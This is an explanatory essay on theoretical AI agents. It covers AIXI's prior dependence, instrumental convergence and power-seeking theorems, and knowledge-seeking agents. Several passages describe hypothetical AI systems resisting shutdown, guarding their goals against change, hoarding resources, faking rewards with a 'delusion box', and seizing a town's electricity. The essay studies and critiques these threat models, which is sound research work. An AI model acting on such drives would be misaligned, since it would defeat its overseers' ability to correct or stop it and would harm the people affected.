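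### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter prove this by constructing a prior that makes AIXI follow any policy they choose, as long as a computer can carry it out. Suppose the policy is to wash dishes every day and rewards range from 0 to 1.

They start with an ordinary mixture of all computable environments, which they call *ξ* (xi). Then they define one more environment, *ν*, which behaves exactly like *ξ* as long as the agent washes dishes. If the agent ever does anything else, *ν* pays zero reward forever. Leike and Hutter call this going to hell. The new prior combines the two:

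*ξ*′ = ½ *ν* + (*ε*/2) *ξ*

The number *ε* (epsilon) can be any positive number, however small. With *ε* = 0.1, the punishing world gets a weight of 0.5 and the ordinary mixture gets 0.05. The theory allows starting weights that add up to less than 1. Rescaled to add up to 1, these weights are about 0.91 and 0.09. Every computable environment still has some weight, so the prior counts as universal.

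As long as the agent washes dishes, *ν* and *ξ* assign the same probability to everything that happens. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies both weights by the same number, and after a million days of dishwashing they are still 0.91 and 0.09. The agent cannot collect evidence against the punishing world while it follows the policy.

Now suppose that dishwashing earns 0.3 on average and that, according to the ordinary mixture, driving a van would earn 0.9.

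| Choice | Reward in the ordinary mixture (weight 0.09) | Reward in the punishing world (weight 0.91) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep washing dishes | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Drive a van | 0.9 | 0 | about 0.08 |
| Take a perfect job | 1 | 0 | about 0.09 |

Leaving for even a perfect job has an expected value of only 0.1/1.1, because there is a 91% chance that it leads to nothing. The agent therefore keeps washing dishes whenever it expects more than 0.1 from doing so. With a smaller *ε*, it stays for even lower rewards. At *ε* = 0.01, leaving is always worth less than 0.01, so the agent will keep following a policy that earns barely a hundredth of what is possible.

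If the real world is an ordinary one, a single departure would be enough to show it. The punishing world rules out any positive reward after a departure, so one day's pay as a driver would reduce that world's weight to zero. The agent can calculate this too, but by its own probabilities, the expected loss from the experiment far exceeds the expected gain.

A prior can have less influence on an agent that looks only a short way ahead. Leike and Hutter consider an agent that earns 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly, with a dogmatic prior for a policy that gets only every third bit right. The agent averages 1/3, which is worse than flipping a coin. An agent that cares only about the next reward escapes this policy. Once it has learned the sequence, it expects almost no reward for following the policy on bits the policy gets wrong, so the threat of zero reward for deviating can't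 deter it.

### Imitation and unstable scores

A universal learner can therefore imitate any computable policy. Rewards beyond some distant point hardly count, so Leike and Hutter choose *ε* small enough that the agent follows the policy until then. Its total reward can thus be made arbitrarily close to what the policy would earn in any environment. If the agent has a finite lifetime, then for every policy there is a reference machine on which AIXI follows that policy exactly.

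Under another of their priors, AIXI has no reason to prefer any sequence of actions. Suppose it has two possible actions and lives for 100 steps. The machine first reads 100 random bits, then uses one at each step to decide whether to swap the two actions before passing them on to the world. Every sequence of actions then leads to the same distribution of results, so AIXI's behaviour depends on how it breaks ties.

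The Legg-Hutter score uses the same weights and is just as unstable. One of the paper's corollaries, "Some AIXIs are Stupid", gives AIXI a dogmatic prior for a policy with almost the lowest possible score. Under the original weights, this AIXI also scores close to the minimum.

Changing the measure has a similar effect. Suppose the testers give 90% of the weight to a world where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.1, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.9. There is also a machine on which doing nothing gets almost the highest score.

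Researchers had also defended AIXI with a weaker standard called Pareto optimality. A policy meets it if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI meets this standard, but Leike and Hutter show that every policy does. If another policy differs from a given one, there is a first moment at which they act differently. Some environment gives full reward forever after the given policy's action at that moment and no reward after the other's, so the other policy does worse there.

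AIXI still learns to predict the results of its own policy correctly. In worlds where an agent can always recover from its mistakes, a Bayesian learner that looks further and further ahead eventually acts optimally.

A designer can also remove the prior's influence by forcing the agent to explore, but few owners would want to accept the risks. Leike and Hutter cite an agent called BayesExp, whose average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whichever machine defines its prior. But it has to take actions that it predicts are very likely to be harmful or dangerous. It can also meet the performance standard by entering a trap, since even the best possible policy earns very little there.

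### The search for a natural machine

An obvious objection is that nobody would choose such a machine. Leike and Hutter agree that theirs are unnatural. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also describes them as unnatural and adds a third bad example, the Gödel prior. But it is hard to say what makes a machine natural.

In 2010 Markus Müller looked for a neutral way to weight universal computers. He imagined them randomly emulating one another, on the theory that unnatural computers should be hard to emulate and so should come up rarely. If the process settled down, the share of time spent on each computer would give its weight, but he proved that it never does. His abstract, which appears in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), reports that restricting the process to some smaller classes of computers might remove part of the dependence on the choice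 of computer.

Another idea is to accept only machines with short translators to and from a standard machine. Leike and Hutter calculated the lengths of these translators for their own bad machines. With *ε* = 0.1, running the standard machine on the dogmatic one takes at most 4 extra bits. The translator in the other direction gets longer as the policy gets more complex, so a dogma as simple as "do nothing" would be hard to exclude this way. This approach also requires choosing a standard machine, which is the original problem.

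Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, made more progress by requiring symmetry. They allow punishments as well as rewards, and consider machines that treat the two symmetrically. On such a machine, any agent that ignores its rewards scores exactly 0, which fits the intuition that an agent shouldn't get credit for results it pays no attention to. Symmetry excludes the machine on which doing nothing scores as highly intelligent, but it still leaves many machines to choose from.

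*A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity* (2020) argues from experience that the choice of machine seems to matter much less than the theory allows, unless someone deliberately chooses a bad one. This is reassuring for measuring the complexity of strings, where the theory already limits the effect of a bad choice. It is weaker evidence about agents, because they can avoid the observations that would correct them.

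A more radical response is to keep only the conclusions that hold on every machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) does this in a theory that predicts what an observer will see next. The approach works there because the predictions of different machines stay close in the long run. The same rule would leave almost no conclusions about Legg-Hutter scores, because if two policies ever act differently at a point where reward still counts, the first can score higher on one machine and the second on another.

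Giving the agent a library of human knowledge at the start doesn't solve the problem either. Records of past departures that ended well would rule out a world that punishes all departures, but not one where the punishments start in the future, and some universal Turing machine gives that world a high prior weight. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still lists the bad prior as a reason AIXI may never come to act optimally.

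### Bennett's argument against separating intelligence from goals

The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett draws a much bigger conclusion from these results, that intelligence and goals are not independent. Bennett (2023) uses the term "computational dualism" for treating software as a mind separate from the hardware that runs it. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis*, Bennett (2025) uses this idea to argue against the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. He treats AIXI's reference machine as a kind of body that determines how well AIXI performs, and argues that every body is better suited to some goals than to others.

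The proof is in *How to Build Conscious Machines* (Bennett, 2025). It uses *f*₁ for the software, *f*₂ for the hardware that turns software into behaviour, and *f*₃ for the environment, which determines whether the behaviour succeeds. Success means that *f*₃(*f*₂(*f*₁)) = 1.

- For any environment, some hardware succeeds whatever software it runs, because its behaviour is hard-wired. And for any software, some hardware makes it fail. So intelligence depends on the body.
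- Any fixed combination of hardware and software behaves in a particular way, and that behaviour succeeds in some environments and fails in others. So the body is not neutral between goals.
- Intelligence depends on the body and the body favours certain goals, so intelligence is "inevitably goal directed".

Leike and Hutter's results support the first step of Bennett's argument, that it makes little sense to call a program intelligent without saying what runs it. But this doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis, which is a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. To refute it, Bennett would need to identify a level of intelligence and a goal that no system could combine. Showing that performance depends on the body doesn't do that, because a system whose body suits some goals better than others can still pursue different goals with the same body.

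AIXI is a counterexample because designers can keep the reference machine fixed and change only the utility function, as Wyeth and Hutter do, and get equally good learners with different goals. The two plant robots had the same prior but opposite goals.

The second step of the proof also uses "goal" in an unusual way, to mean any standard that the system's behaviour happens to meet. By this definition, a stone has the goal of lying still and achieves it. Goals defined this way can't be separated from ability, but that follows from the definition and doesn't show whether a brilliant learner could pursue a stupid aim.

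A weaker version of the argument is sound. A real body makes some goals much easier to achieve than others, so intelligence and goals may well be correlated in practice even if every combination of the two is possible. Bennett advises adjusting the whole system around an AI as well as the AI itself, and this advice doesn't depend on the stronger conclusion.

### Whether a prior is a kind of goal

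Bennett could reply that the dogmatic agent acts as if dishwashing were its goal, and that having a goal is just acting this way. Behaviour alone may indeed not distinguish a prior from a goal, because AIXI multiplies weights by rewards, and a change in either can have the same effect on the product.

Suppose a second agent has an ordinary prior and knows that dishwashing yields a reward of 0.3 and driving 0.9, but its objective counts any reward earned outside the kitchen at one-eleventh of its value. It therefore values driving at about 0.08, as the dogmatic agent does. Both agents wash dishes every day, so someone who only watches them work can't tell which is which.

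The two agents behave differently after somebody forces each of them to drive a van for a day. The agent with the dogmatic prior receives the reward for driving, which rules out the world where it would be punished. It keeps driving because the reward is 0.9, compared with 0.3 for washing dishes. The other agent learns nothing new and returns to the dishes. The right evidence can change what an agent concludes from its prior, but it doesn't change a final goal. However, an agent with a dogmatic prior will avoid that evidence for as long as it can.

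Learning capacity and the objective don't fully determine what even an ideal learner does. Two AIXIs with the same reward and the same unlimited computing power can behave completely differently if their priors differ. A defender of the capacity claim might answer that a dogmatic agent is a bad learner, so the prior is part of learning capacity. That seems right as common sense, but the same agent gets the top score when its own machine supplies the weights. Calling it a bad learner therefore requires a neutral machine, and nobody has found one.

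Leike and Hutter designed these priors to cause problems. They proved that a universal prior can be disastrous, but did not establish how often a reasonable one would be.

### What the model leaves out

Nobody can run AIXI, because its weights depend on the same uncomputable complexities as the Legg-Hutter formula, and choosing the best policy across all the environments is even harder. None of the environments on its list contains an AIXI, because AIXI is harder to compute than any of them.

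*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but doesn't expect to be changed by anything in the game. A real AI, however, runs on a computer inside the world it acts on.

The most direct repair is to let the agent predict its own actions by the same rules as everything else. Wyeth and Hutter call this version joint AIXI and prove that its predictions can fail even in a very simple world, which returns whatever number the agent enters. The proof assumes that an adversary picks the actions, and they don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such actions itself. A standard rescaling of the probabilities fixes the problem in worlds without chance.

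Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of reflective AIXI, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed in 2015. It adds an oracle, a device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. The agent is then no harder to compute than the worlds it considers, so it can reason about a world that includes agents like itself. A procedure exists that approaches the agent's behaviour the longer it runs. But the model still assumes unlimited computation, and Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how such an agent would treat the chance to improve itself.

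The video-game picture also leaves out how a real system acquires its goal. Training a neural network repeatedly overwrites its policy, but nothing that happens in the world can overwrite AIXI's policy. AIXI pursues its reward by definition, so the theory doesn't explain how a learner could train on one objective and end up pursuing another.

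## Intermediate goals that most objectives share, from 2008

The two plant robots did opposite things with the same cactus because one owner rewarded a living plant and the other a dead one. But suppose the pot has a label on the back. After the plant droops, reading the label would raise either robot's expected reward by about 0.27, so both have the same reason to turn the pot around. Someone who didn't know which owner had set the reward could still predict that the robot would turn the pot.

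Since 2008, researchers have argued that much of a capable system's behaviour can be predicted from intermediate goals that most objectives share, and that some of this behaviour is dangerous. If they are right, both claims about superintelligence need amending. The objective would still determine a system's final goal, but many different objectives would lead it through the same intermediate steps. A system built for no particular use might resist being switched off, whatever use its makers then chose for it.

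### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro presented the argument at a workshop in 2008. In the published transcript, *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2009), he predicts that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system will converge on one kind of architecture as it learns and improves itself. *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007), a summary on his website, lists what such systems will be driven to do:

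- model their own operation and improve themselves
- clarify their goals and express them as a utility function
- act more like the rational agents of economics
- protect the utility function from changes, and the measurement of utility from corruption
- protect themselves from harm
- acquire resources and use them efficiently

Omohundro acknowledges that some exceptional systems would want to change their utility functions. He also defines a drive as a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so his definition allows for designers to counteract it.

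The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, restated the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis. According to the thesis, certain things are useful for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People fill out their tax returns without any urge to do so, because the trouble caused by not filing would interfere with their other plans.

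Bostrom's examples include a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. If somebody switches it off today, it will calculate no digits tomorrow, so it has a reason to keep running even if it doesn't value its own survival. Any agent whose goal extends into the future has a similar reason.

If its owners reprogram the machine to count grains of sand, it will also stop producing digits. It therefore has a reason to prevent changes to its final goal, although it will still change its plans when it learns something new. Bostrom thinks that for software, keeping the same goal matters even more than survival, because a program can copy itself, and a copy with the same goal will continue the work. However, an agent might adopt a new final goal of keeping its promises, and let others inspect it, so that they would trust it in a deal.

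Self-improvement helps because better reasoning leads to better decisions, and better technology helps for similar reasons. But the benefits of either don't always justify the resources it takes. The larva of the sea squirt, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

Resources are useful for almost anything, and an agent with very advanced technology could collect them easily. In Bostrom's example, an agent that cares only about a small region of space would still have reason to gather resources from elsewhere, so it could build defences around the region and computers to plan what to do inside it. He thinks this reasoning is weaker for agents that lack such technology or face equally powerful rivals.

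In this argument, people are possible threats to the machine and physical resources it could use. A pi-calculating machine might promote human welfare, but only as long as that was the best way to get more digits. Bostrom doesn't claim to know what such a machine would plan, but he expects more intelligent agents to be better at recognising what would help them. On his account, greater capacity therefore makes the common intermediate steps more likely.

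### A fork with four end states

Suppose an agent is at a fork. The left path leads to room A, and the right path leads to a junction with doors to rooms B, C and D. The agent stays permanently in whichever room it enters, and it cares only about that room's reward. We don't know the rewards, so we treat them as independent random draws from the same distribution, such as the uniform distribution from 0 to 1.

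Each of the four rooms has a 25% chance of being the best. The optimal policy goes right at the junction whenever the best room is B, C or D, which is 75% of the time. Its direction is therefore easier to predict than its final room, since a guess at any particular room is right only 25% of the time.

If room A stands for being switched off, three-quarters of the possible objectives give the agent a reason to avoid it. With 99 rooms beyond the junction, 99% do. The agent's patience also matters. If it cared only about its next reward, and the junction had a reward from the same distribution, it would go right under half of the objectives.

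### The theorem of Turner and colleagues

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a much more general result. They assume a world with a finite number of states, where the agent always knows which state it is in and each state has a reward. Actions move the agent between states, sometimes with an element of chance. The agent follows an optimal policy, meaning no other policy would earn more total reward when later rewards count for less, according to a discount rate *γ* (gamma) between 0 and 1.

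They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it with this formula:

POWER(*s*, *γ*) = (1 − *γ*)/*γ* × the average of [*V*\*(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)] over the possible reward functions

- *s* is the state the agent is in, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being there. The formula subtracts this reward because the agent can't control where it already is.
- *V*\*(*s*, *γ*) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy earns from that state onwards.
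- (1 − *γ*)/*γ* converts the total into an average per step, which stops it from growing without limit as *γ* approaches 1.

In the example, room A has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw between 0 and 1. The junction has a power of 3/4, because an agent there gets the best of three draws, which averages 3/4. Power in this sense doesn't require control over others, so an agent has more of it at the junction than in room A even if the building is otherwise empty.

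The theorem doesn't require the rewards to be drawn independently. Suppose the rewards are 10 for A, 6 for B, 3 for C and 1 for D, so that the agent goes left. There are 24 ways to arrange these four numbers among the four rooms. The 10 lands in room A in 6 of them and beyond the junction in the other 18, where the agent goes right instead. Turner and colleagues call the full set of arrangements an orbit.

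The proof uses symmetry to avoid counting every case. If left is best in an arrangement, swapping the rewards of A and B makes right best. The swap never turns two different arrangements into the same one, so right is best in at least as many arrangements as left, which is all "most" means in the theorem. This works because the right side contains a copy of everything the left offers, a room to stay in, plus some extra options. The majority in the example is larger because room A can be swapped with any of three rooms.

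Agents that maximise their average reward in the long run tend to avoid shutdown, because a state that an agent can never leave counts as a single end state. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Pac-Man that keeps the maze and the ghosts but varies the rewards. For most rewards, the optimal policy avoids immediate death, even though most of these rewards look nothing like the game's usual score. The same tendency can be harmless or even welcome. An optimal robot in a room with a vase will usually avoid breaking it immediately, since a broken vase leaves fewer options.

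Turner and colleagues' more alarming conclusion, that optimal agents will accumulate resources at the expense of others, is a conjecture. They had no formal account of when agents that seek power in their sense tend to disempower anyone else.

### Whether goals are like random draws

The shuffling argument treats every arrangement of rewards alike, but designers choose rewards for a purpose. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that we want to know what will happen given the choices designers are likely to make. Turner and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They agree that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad replies that someone still has to show that this is hard, because the theorem assumes nothing about designers.

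Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, illustrates the objection with an old lady crossing the street. He values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. If we shuffle these values among the four acts, a crime has the highest value in 18 of the 24 arrangements, as in the example of the four rooms. Yet it would be odd to conclude that he had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal. Adding more crimes to the list would raise the percentage without making him any more dangerous.

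This seems right about people, because upbringing doesn't assign values at random. Whether it applies to AI depends on how closely training ties a system's learned goal to what its designers wanted. If that tie is loose, training could produce some of the shuffled versions. The theorem can't settle this because it doesn't model training.

The count also depends on how we divide the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. In the example, replacing room A with nine dreams would give twelve end states, and the optimal policy would then go left 75% of the time.

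One could conclude that designers can make most agents harmless by teaching them about Dreamland. Or one could say, as Thorstad is inclined to think, that any sensible agent would see the dreams as much the same and value them similarly. If so, the number of end states doesn't reliably show whether an agent would avoid shutdown. AIXI's prior had a similar weakness, since its results depended on the language used to describe the worlds.

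In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence, Sia, has random goals. Sia's desires assign a value to every way the world could turn out. The values are independent of one another, and none is expected to be higher than the rest. In a one-off choice between any two actions, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either, but Gallow finds three biases in more complicated choices.

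- Sia favours actions that leave less to chance. The value of a certain outcome is a single draw, but the value of a gamble is an average of several. Averages are less often extreme, so a gamble is less often the best of three or more options.
- She favours actions that give her more choices later, for the same reason that the agent at the fork favours the junction.
- She tends to keep her desires. Suppose she can keep them and choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that will make her take the first prize. Changing leads to one possible outcome, while keeping gives her the better of two. If all three outcomes have values from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times in three.

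The last result is relevant to an objection in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (Helena Ward, Jen Semler et al.), which argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that changes its goal never fails to pursue a goal it has. On this view, a student who drops chemistry after losing interest in medicine isn't being irrational. But Sia compares keeping and changing her desires while she still has the old ones, so she will usually keep them even if rationality doesn't require it.

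Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. A preference for more choices can work against survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. If her desires are random and she commits to a plan in advance, she will probably play, because most of the available plans start with a round of roulette.

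He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't choose either.

### From optimal policies to trained systems

Real systems are almost never optimal, so Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* extends the results to other ways of making decisions, including random choice and choices based on learning. The key condition is that the procedure is retargetable, meaning that someone can change its aim by changing a setting such as the reward. If many more settings point it towards the junction than towards room A, it will tend to go to the junction even if it often makes mistakes.

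This answers the complaint about optimality, but a trained system may not aim at its reward. Turner himself has since criticised the original paper for treating reward as an agent's goal, when in training it is a signal that shapes the agent. He now considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about AI alignment, and regrets the thousands of hours he spent on theorems about them. He thinks the later paper has this problem to a lesser extent, because it also covers learned policies.

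Thorstad offers informal evidence about language models. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined an AI with the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible, which gives everyone tumours to test its drugs. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose it was a superintelligence with this sole aim, and it suggested sensible research strategies. When he asked whether it would infect people with tumours, it said it would not, because it would want to prevent suffering. He then gave it the goal of opening chests in a game, and it rejected the idea of hoarding keys instead of opening chests.

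In both cases the model interpreted the assigned goal much as a reasonable person would, which somewhat supports the capacity claim. But Thorstad pointed out the problem with a plan and tested what the model said about it. A model working alone on a long task would have to notice the problem itself and act accordingly.

### How far an agent would go

An agent that would benefit from power might still not pursue it, or might stop long before it harmed anyone. Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe requires a much stronger claim than Bostrom's thesis, namely that agents will want power enough to disempower humanity permanently.

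Some people reply that a superintelligence could acquire power so easily that the drawbacks would hardly matter. Gallow points out that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply already assumes something about what the superintelligence wants. An agent that would rather calculate pi may count every minute spent acquiring power as a drawback.

Many tasks also give little reason to gather resources. If Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, Gallow notes, improving herself first would keep you waiting. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, gives the example of buying a stick of gum at the corner shop, where a million dollars is no more use than one. For many goals, a moderate amount of resources works as well as an enormous amount. Enormous resources are better than none for almost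 any goal, but an agent rarely has to choose between those two. Sharadin sees no reason to believe that most of the goals a superintelligence is likely to have would need extreme resources. He also notes that defending the argument this way abandons Bostrom's attempt to argue without knowing the goals.

Bostrom had already considered a task with a clear limit, making exactly 32 paperclips. An agent that had made them could still use extra resources to check repeatedly that there were 32 and that each met the specifications. Each check would help less than the one before, but if checking had no drawbacks and the agent had nothing better to do, it would never stop checking.

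A small penalty for each check changes this. Suppose the agent starts out 99% sure of success, and each check, with any repairs, removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The first check adds 0.9 percentage points to its chance of success, the second adds 0.09 and the third 0.009. If the penalty is equivalent to losing 0.05 percentage points, the agent makes two checks and stops.

A limit on the number of paperclips is therefore not enough to limit how many resources the agent seeks. The objective also has to penalize the time, energy or disturbance that further effort involves. Even then, an agent that tries to compute as many digits of pi as possible may never reach a point where the penalty for acquiring more resources outweighs the benefit, and the same could be true of one that tries to learn as much as possible.

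## Systems whose objective is learning itself, from 2011

A developer could take the phrase "optimised for learning" literally and make learning the whole objective, without setting a reward or naming a task. In 2011 the computer scientist Laurent Orseau described such a system, a variant of AIXI that seeks knowledge. It is a useful test of the capacity claim because it is hard to think of a system directed more fully at learning.

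### Knowledge in place of reward

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) objected that AIXI isn't fully autonomous because it depends on a "teacher" who defines its tasks through rewards. His agent needs no teacher and aims only to explore its whole world as well as possible.

This objective is attractive partly because it is hard to cheat. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau describe a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. A reward-seeker would set the box to show the maximum reward forever. If it expected an average reward of 0.5 without the box, it would start using the box by the time it was two-thirds sure the box existed. An agent that scores points for correct predictions would make the box show something predictable, which would blind it to the world.

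A knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the delusion box, which lets an agent alter its own observations. Orseau explained in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013) that an agent can easily fake a reward but can't put new knowledge into the world, because it already knows whatever it puts there. Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. They judged whether each agent behaves as its designers intended, not whether people could safely live near it.

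### A coin and a switch

Researchers then had to decide what counts as knowledge. Orseau's first agent seeks entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain an outcome is. A certain outcome has an entropy of 0, and two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 1 bit. This agent prefers whatever it finds hardest to predict. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, introduced an agent that seeks information instead, meaning a reduction in its uncertainty about which world it is in. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* defines both, and in simplified form the two values of a policy are:

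entropy-seeking value = the expected value of −log₂ *ξ*(*e*)

information-seeking value = the expected value of Ent(*w*) − Ent(*w*′)

- *e* is everything the agent will observe up to some chosen time, and *ξ*(*e*) is the probability that its mixture of possible worlds gives to those observations.
- *w* is the agent's current set of weights for the possible worlds, and *w*′ is the set it will have after the observations.
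- Ent is the entropy of a set of weights. It is 0 when the agent is sure which world it is in.

Suppose an agent can either toss a coin it knows is fair or test a switch it has never tried. The switch is equally likely to be always on or always off.

| Action | Entropy of the result | Information gained |
|---|---|---|
| Toss the coin | 1 bit, every time | 0 |
| Test the switch for the first time | 1 bit | 1 bit |
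| Test the switch again | 0 | 0 |

The entropy-seeker can toss the coin forever and collect 1 bit each time. Testing the switch once is also worth 1 bit, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. If it were 90% sure that the switch was off, the test would be worth only 0.47 bits and the coin would be better. The information-seeker gets nothing from the coin, so it tests the switch in both cases. Orseau told Muehlhauser that his first agent might stare at a detuned television forever.

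The entropy of an observation equals the information the agent expects to gain from it plus noise, which is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent already knew which world it was in. If a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, the first toss has an entropy of 0.81 bits, of which 0.31 is information about the coin and 0.5 is noise. In a world without chance there is no noise, so the two agents behave identically.

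Like the two plant robots, these two agents can have the same beliefs and the same ability to plan and still act differently, even though both could be described as trying to learn as much as possible. This supports the claim that a system's objective determines what it does, even when that objective is learning.

The definition measures only the change in uncertainty, which matters when an agent reasons imperfectly. The plant robot went from being two-thirds sure of a fern to being two-thirds sure of a cactus. Its uncertainty was unchanged, so it gained 0 bits by the formula, although it had changed its mind. A perfect Bayesian never expects to lose information, but a particular observation can leave it less certain than before. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026), which bases a training reward for language models on information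 gain, warns that a misleading document can also make a model less certain. It also seems possible for a model to become more certain because it believes something false, and a reward for certainty alone would encourage that.

### What the theorems and simulations found

Orseau and colleagues proved that the information-seeker, unlike AIXI, also learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. It never has to give up reward to explore, because exploring is its only objective.

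Suppose an information-seeking agent shared the dishwashing agent's beliefs and was 91% sure that leaving the kitchen meant zero reward forever. It would still leave to find out whether this was true, because it treats zero reward as an observation like any other. Finding out would give it about 0.44 bits of information, which it could never get by washing dishes.

In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, Leike and Hutter (2015) describe a case where the entropy-seeker fails even without noisy observations. There are two possible worlds, and only action α lets the agent tell them apart, but 90% of the time α ends the world before the agent sees anything. Action β ends the world half the time and teaches the agent nothing. Unless the probabilities are rescaled to allow for worlds that end, the entropy-seeker values α at 0.43 bits and β at 0.5, so it chooses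 β. Leike and Hutter also show that a program can approach a nearly optimal knowledge-seeking policy by running longer and longer, though it can't determine when it is close.

The information-seeker may eventually run out of things to learn. If it starts with 10 bits of uncertainty about which world it is in, it can't expect to gain more than 10 bits in total. Once it has nothing left to learn, every action has the same value.

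*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) proposes an objective called interactivity that has no such end point. It favours behaviour that keeps getting more complex but that the agent can still predict from its past experience. Under this objective, an agent that stops learning is never optimal. An agent can also keep giving itself new things to learn by changing its own behaviour, which an information-seeker would have no reason to do. In the paper's experiments, deep nonlinear networks, the usual kind, struggled to sustain interactivity, while deep linear networks did better as they grew.

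Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, simulated simplified versions of the knowledge-seekers in a maze on a 10-by-10 grid. When the maze contained a source of random noise, the entropy-seekers fixated on it and stopped exploring, while the information-seeker explored normally. In another run, the information-seeker had visited every reachable square well before step 200 but still had a little to learn. This was because one square gave a reward three times in four, so a square that had given nothing on one visit might still give a reward on the next.

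Surprisingly, in a maze with random rewards, the entropy-seeking agents earned much more reward than an agent designed to maximise reward, and Aslanides had no good explanation. The simulations confirmed the predicted difference between the two kinds of curiosity, but the mazes contained no other agents and no resources to take.

### People and resources in the way of an experiment

Suppose an information-seeking agent has planned an experiment that would give it 5 bits, but it needs electricity that a town is using. If it asks, the town agrees half the time, so asking has an expected value of 2.5 bits. If it takes the electricity without asking, it succeeds 90% of the time, for an expected value of 4.5 bits. The agent takes the electricity because the formula doesn't account for the blackout this causes.

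The town is also a source of information, which could protect it. If the blackout would deprive the agent of 3 bits that it expected to learn by watching the town, asking would be worth 5.5 bits in total and the agent would ask. But this protection lasts only while the agent can still learn from the town. It also gives the agent no reason to be gentle, because some of the most informative experiments on people would be cruel.

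The agent would also have reason to protect itself. Ring and Orseau considered a world that can rewrite an agent's program, and argued that the knowledge-seeker would try to prevent this so that it could keep choosing its actions intelligently. Omohundro predicted the same self-protection for most objectives. Ring and Orseau also expected the threat of death to make the knowledge-seeker more timid.

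Orseau and colleagues proved that the information-seeker avoids traps it can't escape, since it would learn nothing more there. This makes it careful with itself, but not necessarily with anything else. For example, it would not have this reason to avoid burning a library if it had already read the books.

Combining curiosity with reward can make matters worse. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that explore enough to eventually act optimally in any computable world. They proved that if no course of action brings nearly perfect rewards forever, every possible event either happens at some point or the agent can no longer bring it about. Their main example is the agent's own destruction, but the theorem covers any event, so it applies to the library as well. Some of these agents explore in bursts,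 during which they act just like an information-seeker.

### Empowerment

An information-seeking system that takes a town's electricity does so to run an experiment. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that power-seeking can also arise more directly, because a drive to reduce uncertainty and keep options open leads an agent to seek power even when power brings no external reward. They warn that this applies even to an AI scientist that pursues the truth out of pure curiosity.

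Their measure of control is empowerment:

empowerment = the maximum of *I*(*z*; *h*′)

- *z* is the sequence of actions the agent takes over the next few steps.
- *h*′ is the situation that results.
- *I* is mutual information, the number of bits that the result reveals about which actions the agent took.
- The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions.

An agent at the fork with four end rooms can reach any of them, so its empowerment over two steps is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. At the junction, with three rooms left, it is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Inside a room it is 0, because the agent's actions change nothing. A television that shows static whatever button the agent presses also gives it 0 bits, although an entropy-seeker would choose to watch it.

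The argument concerns Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that learns partly by predicting its own actions. It has four steps.

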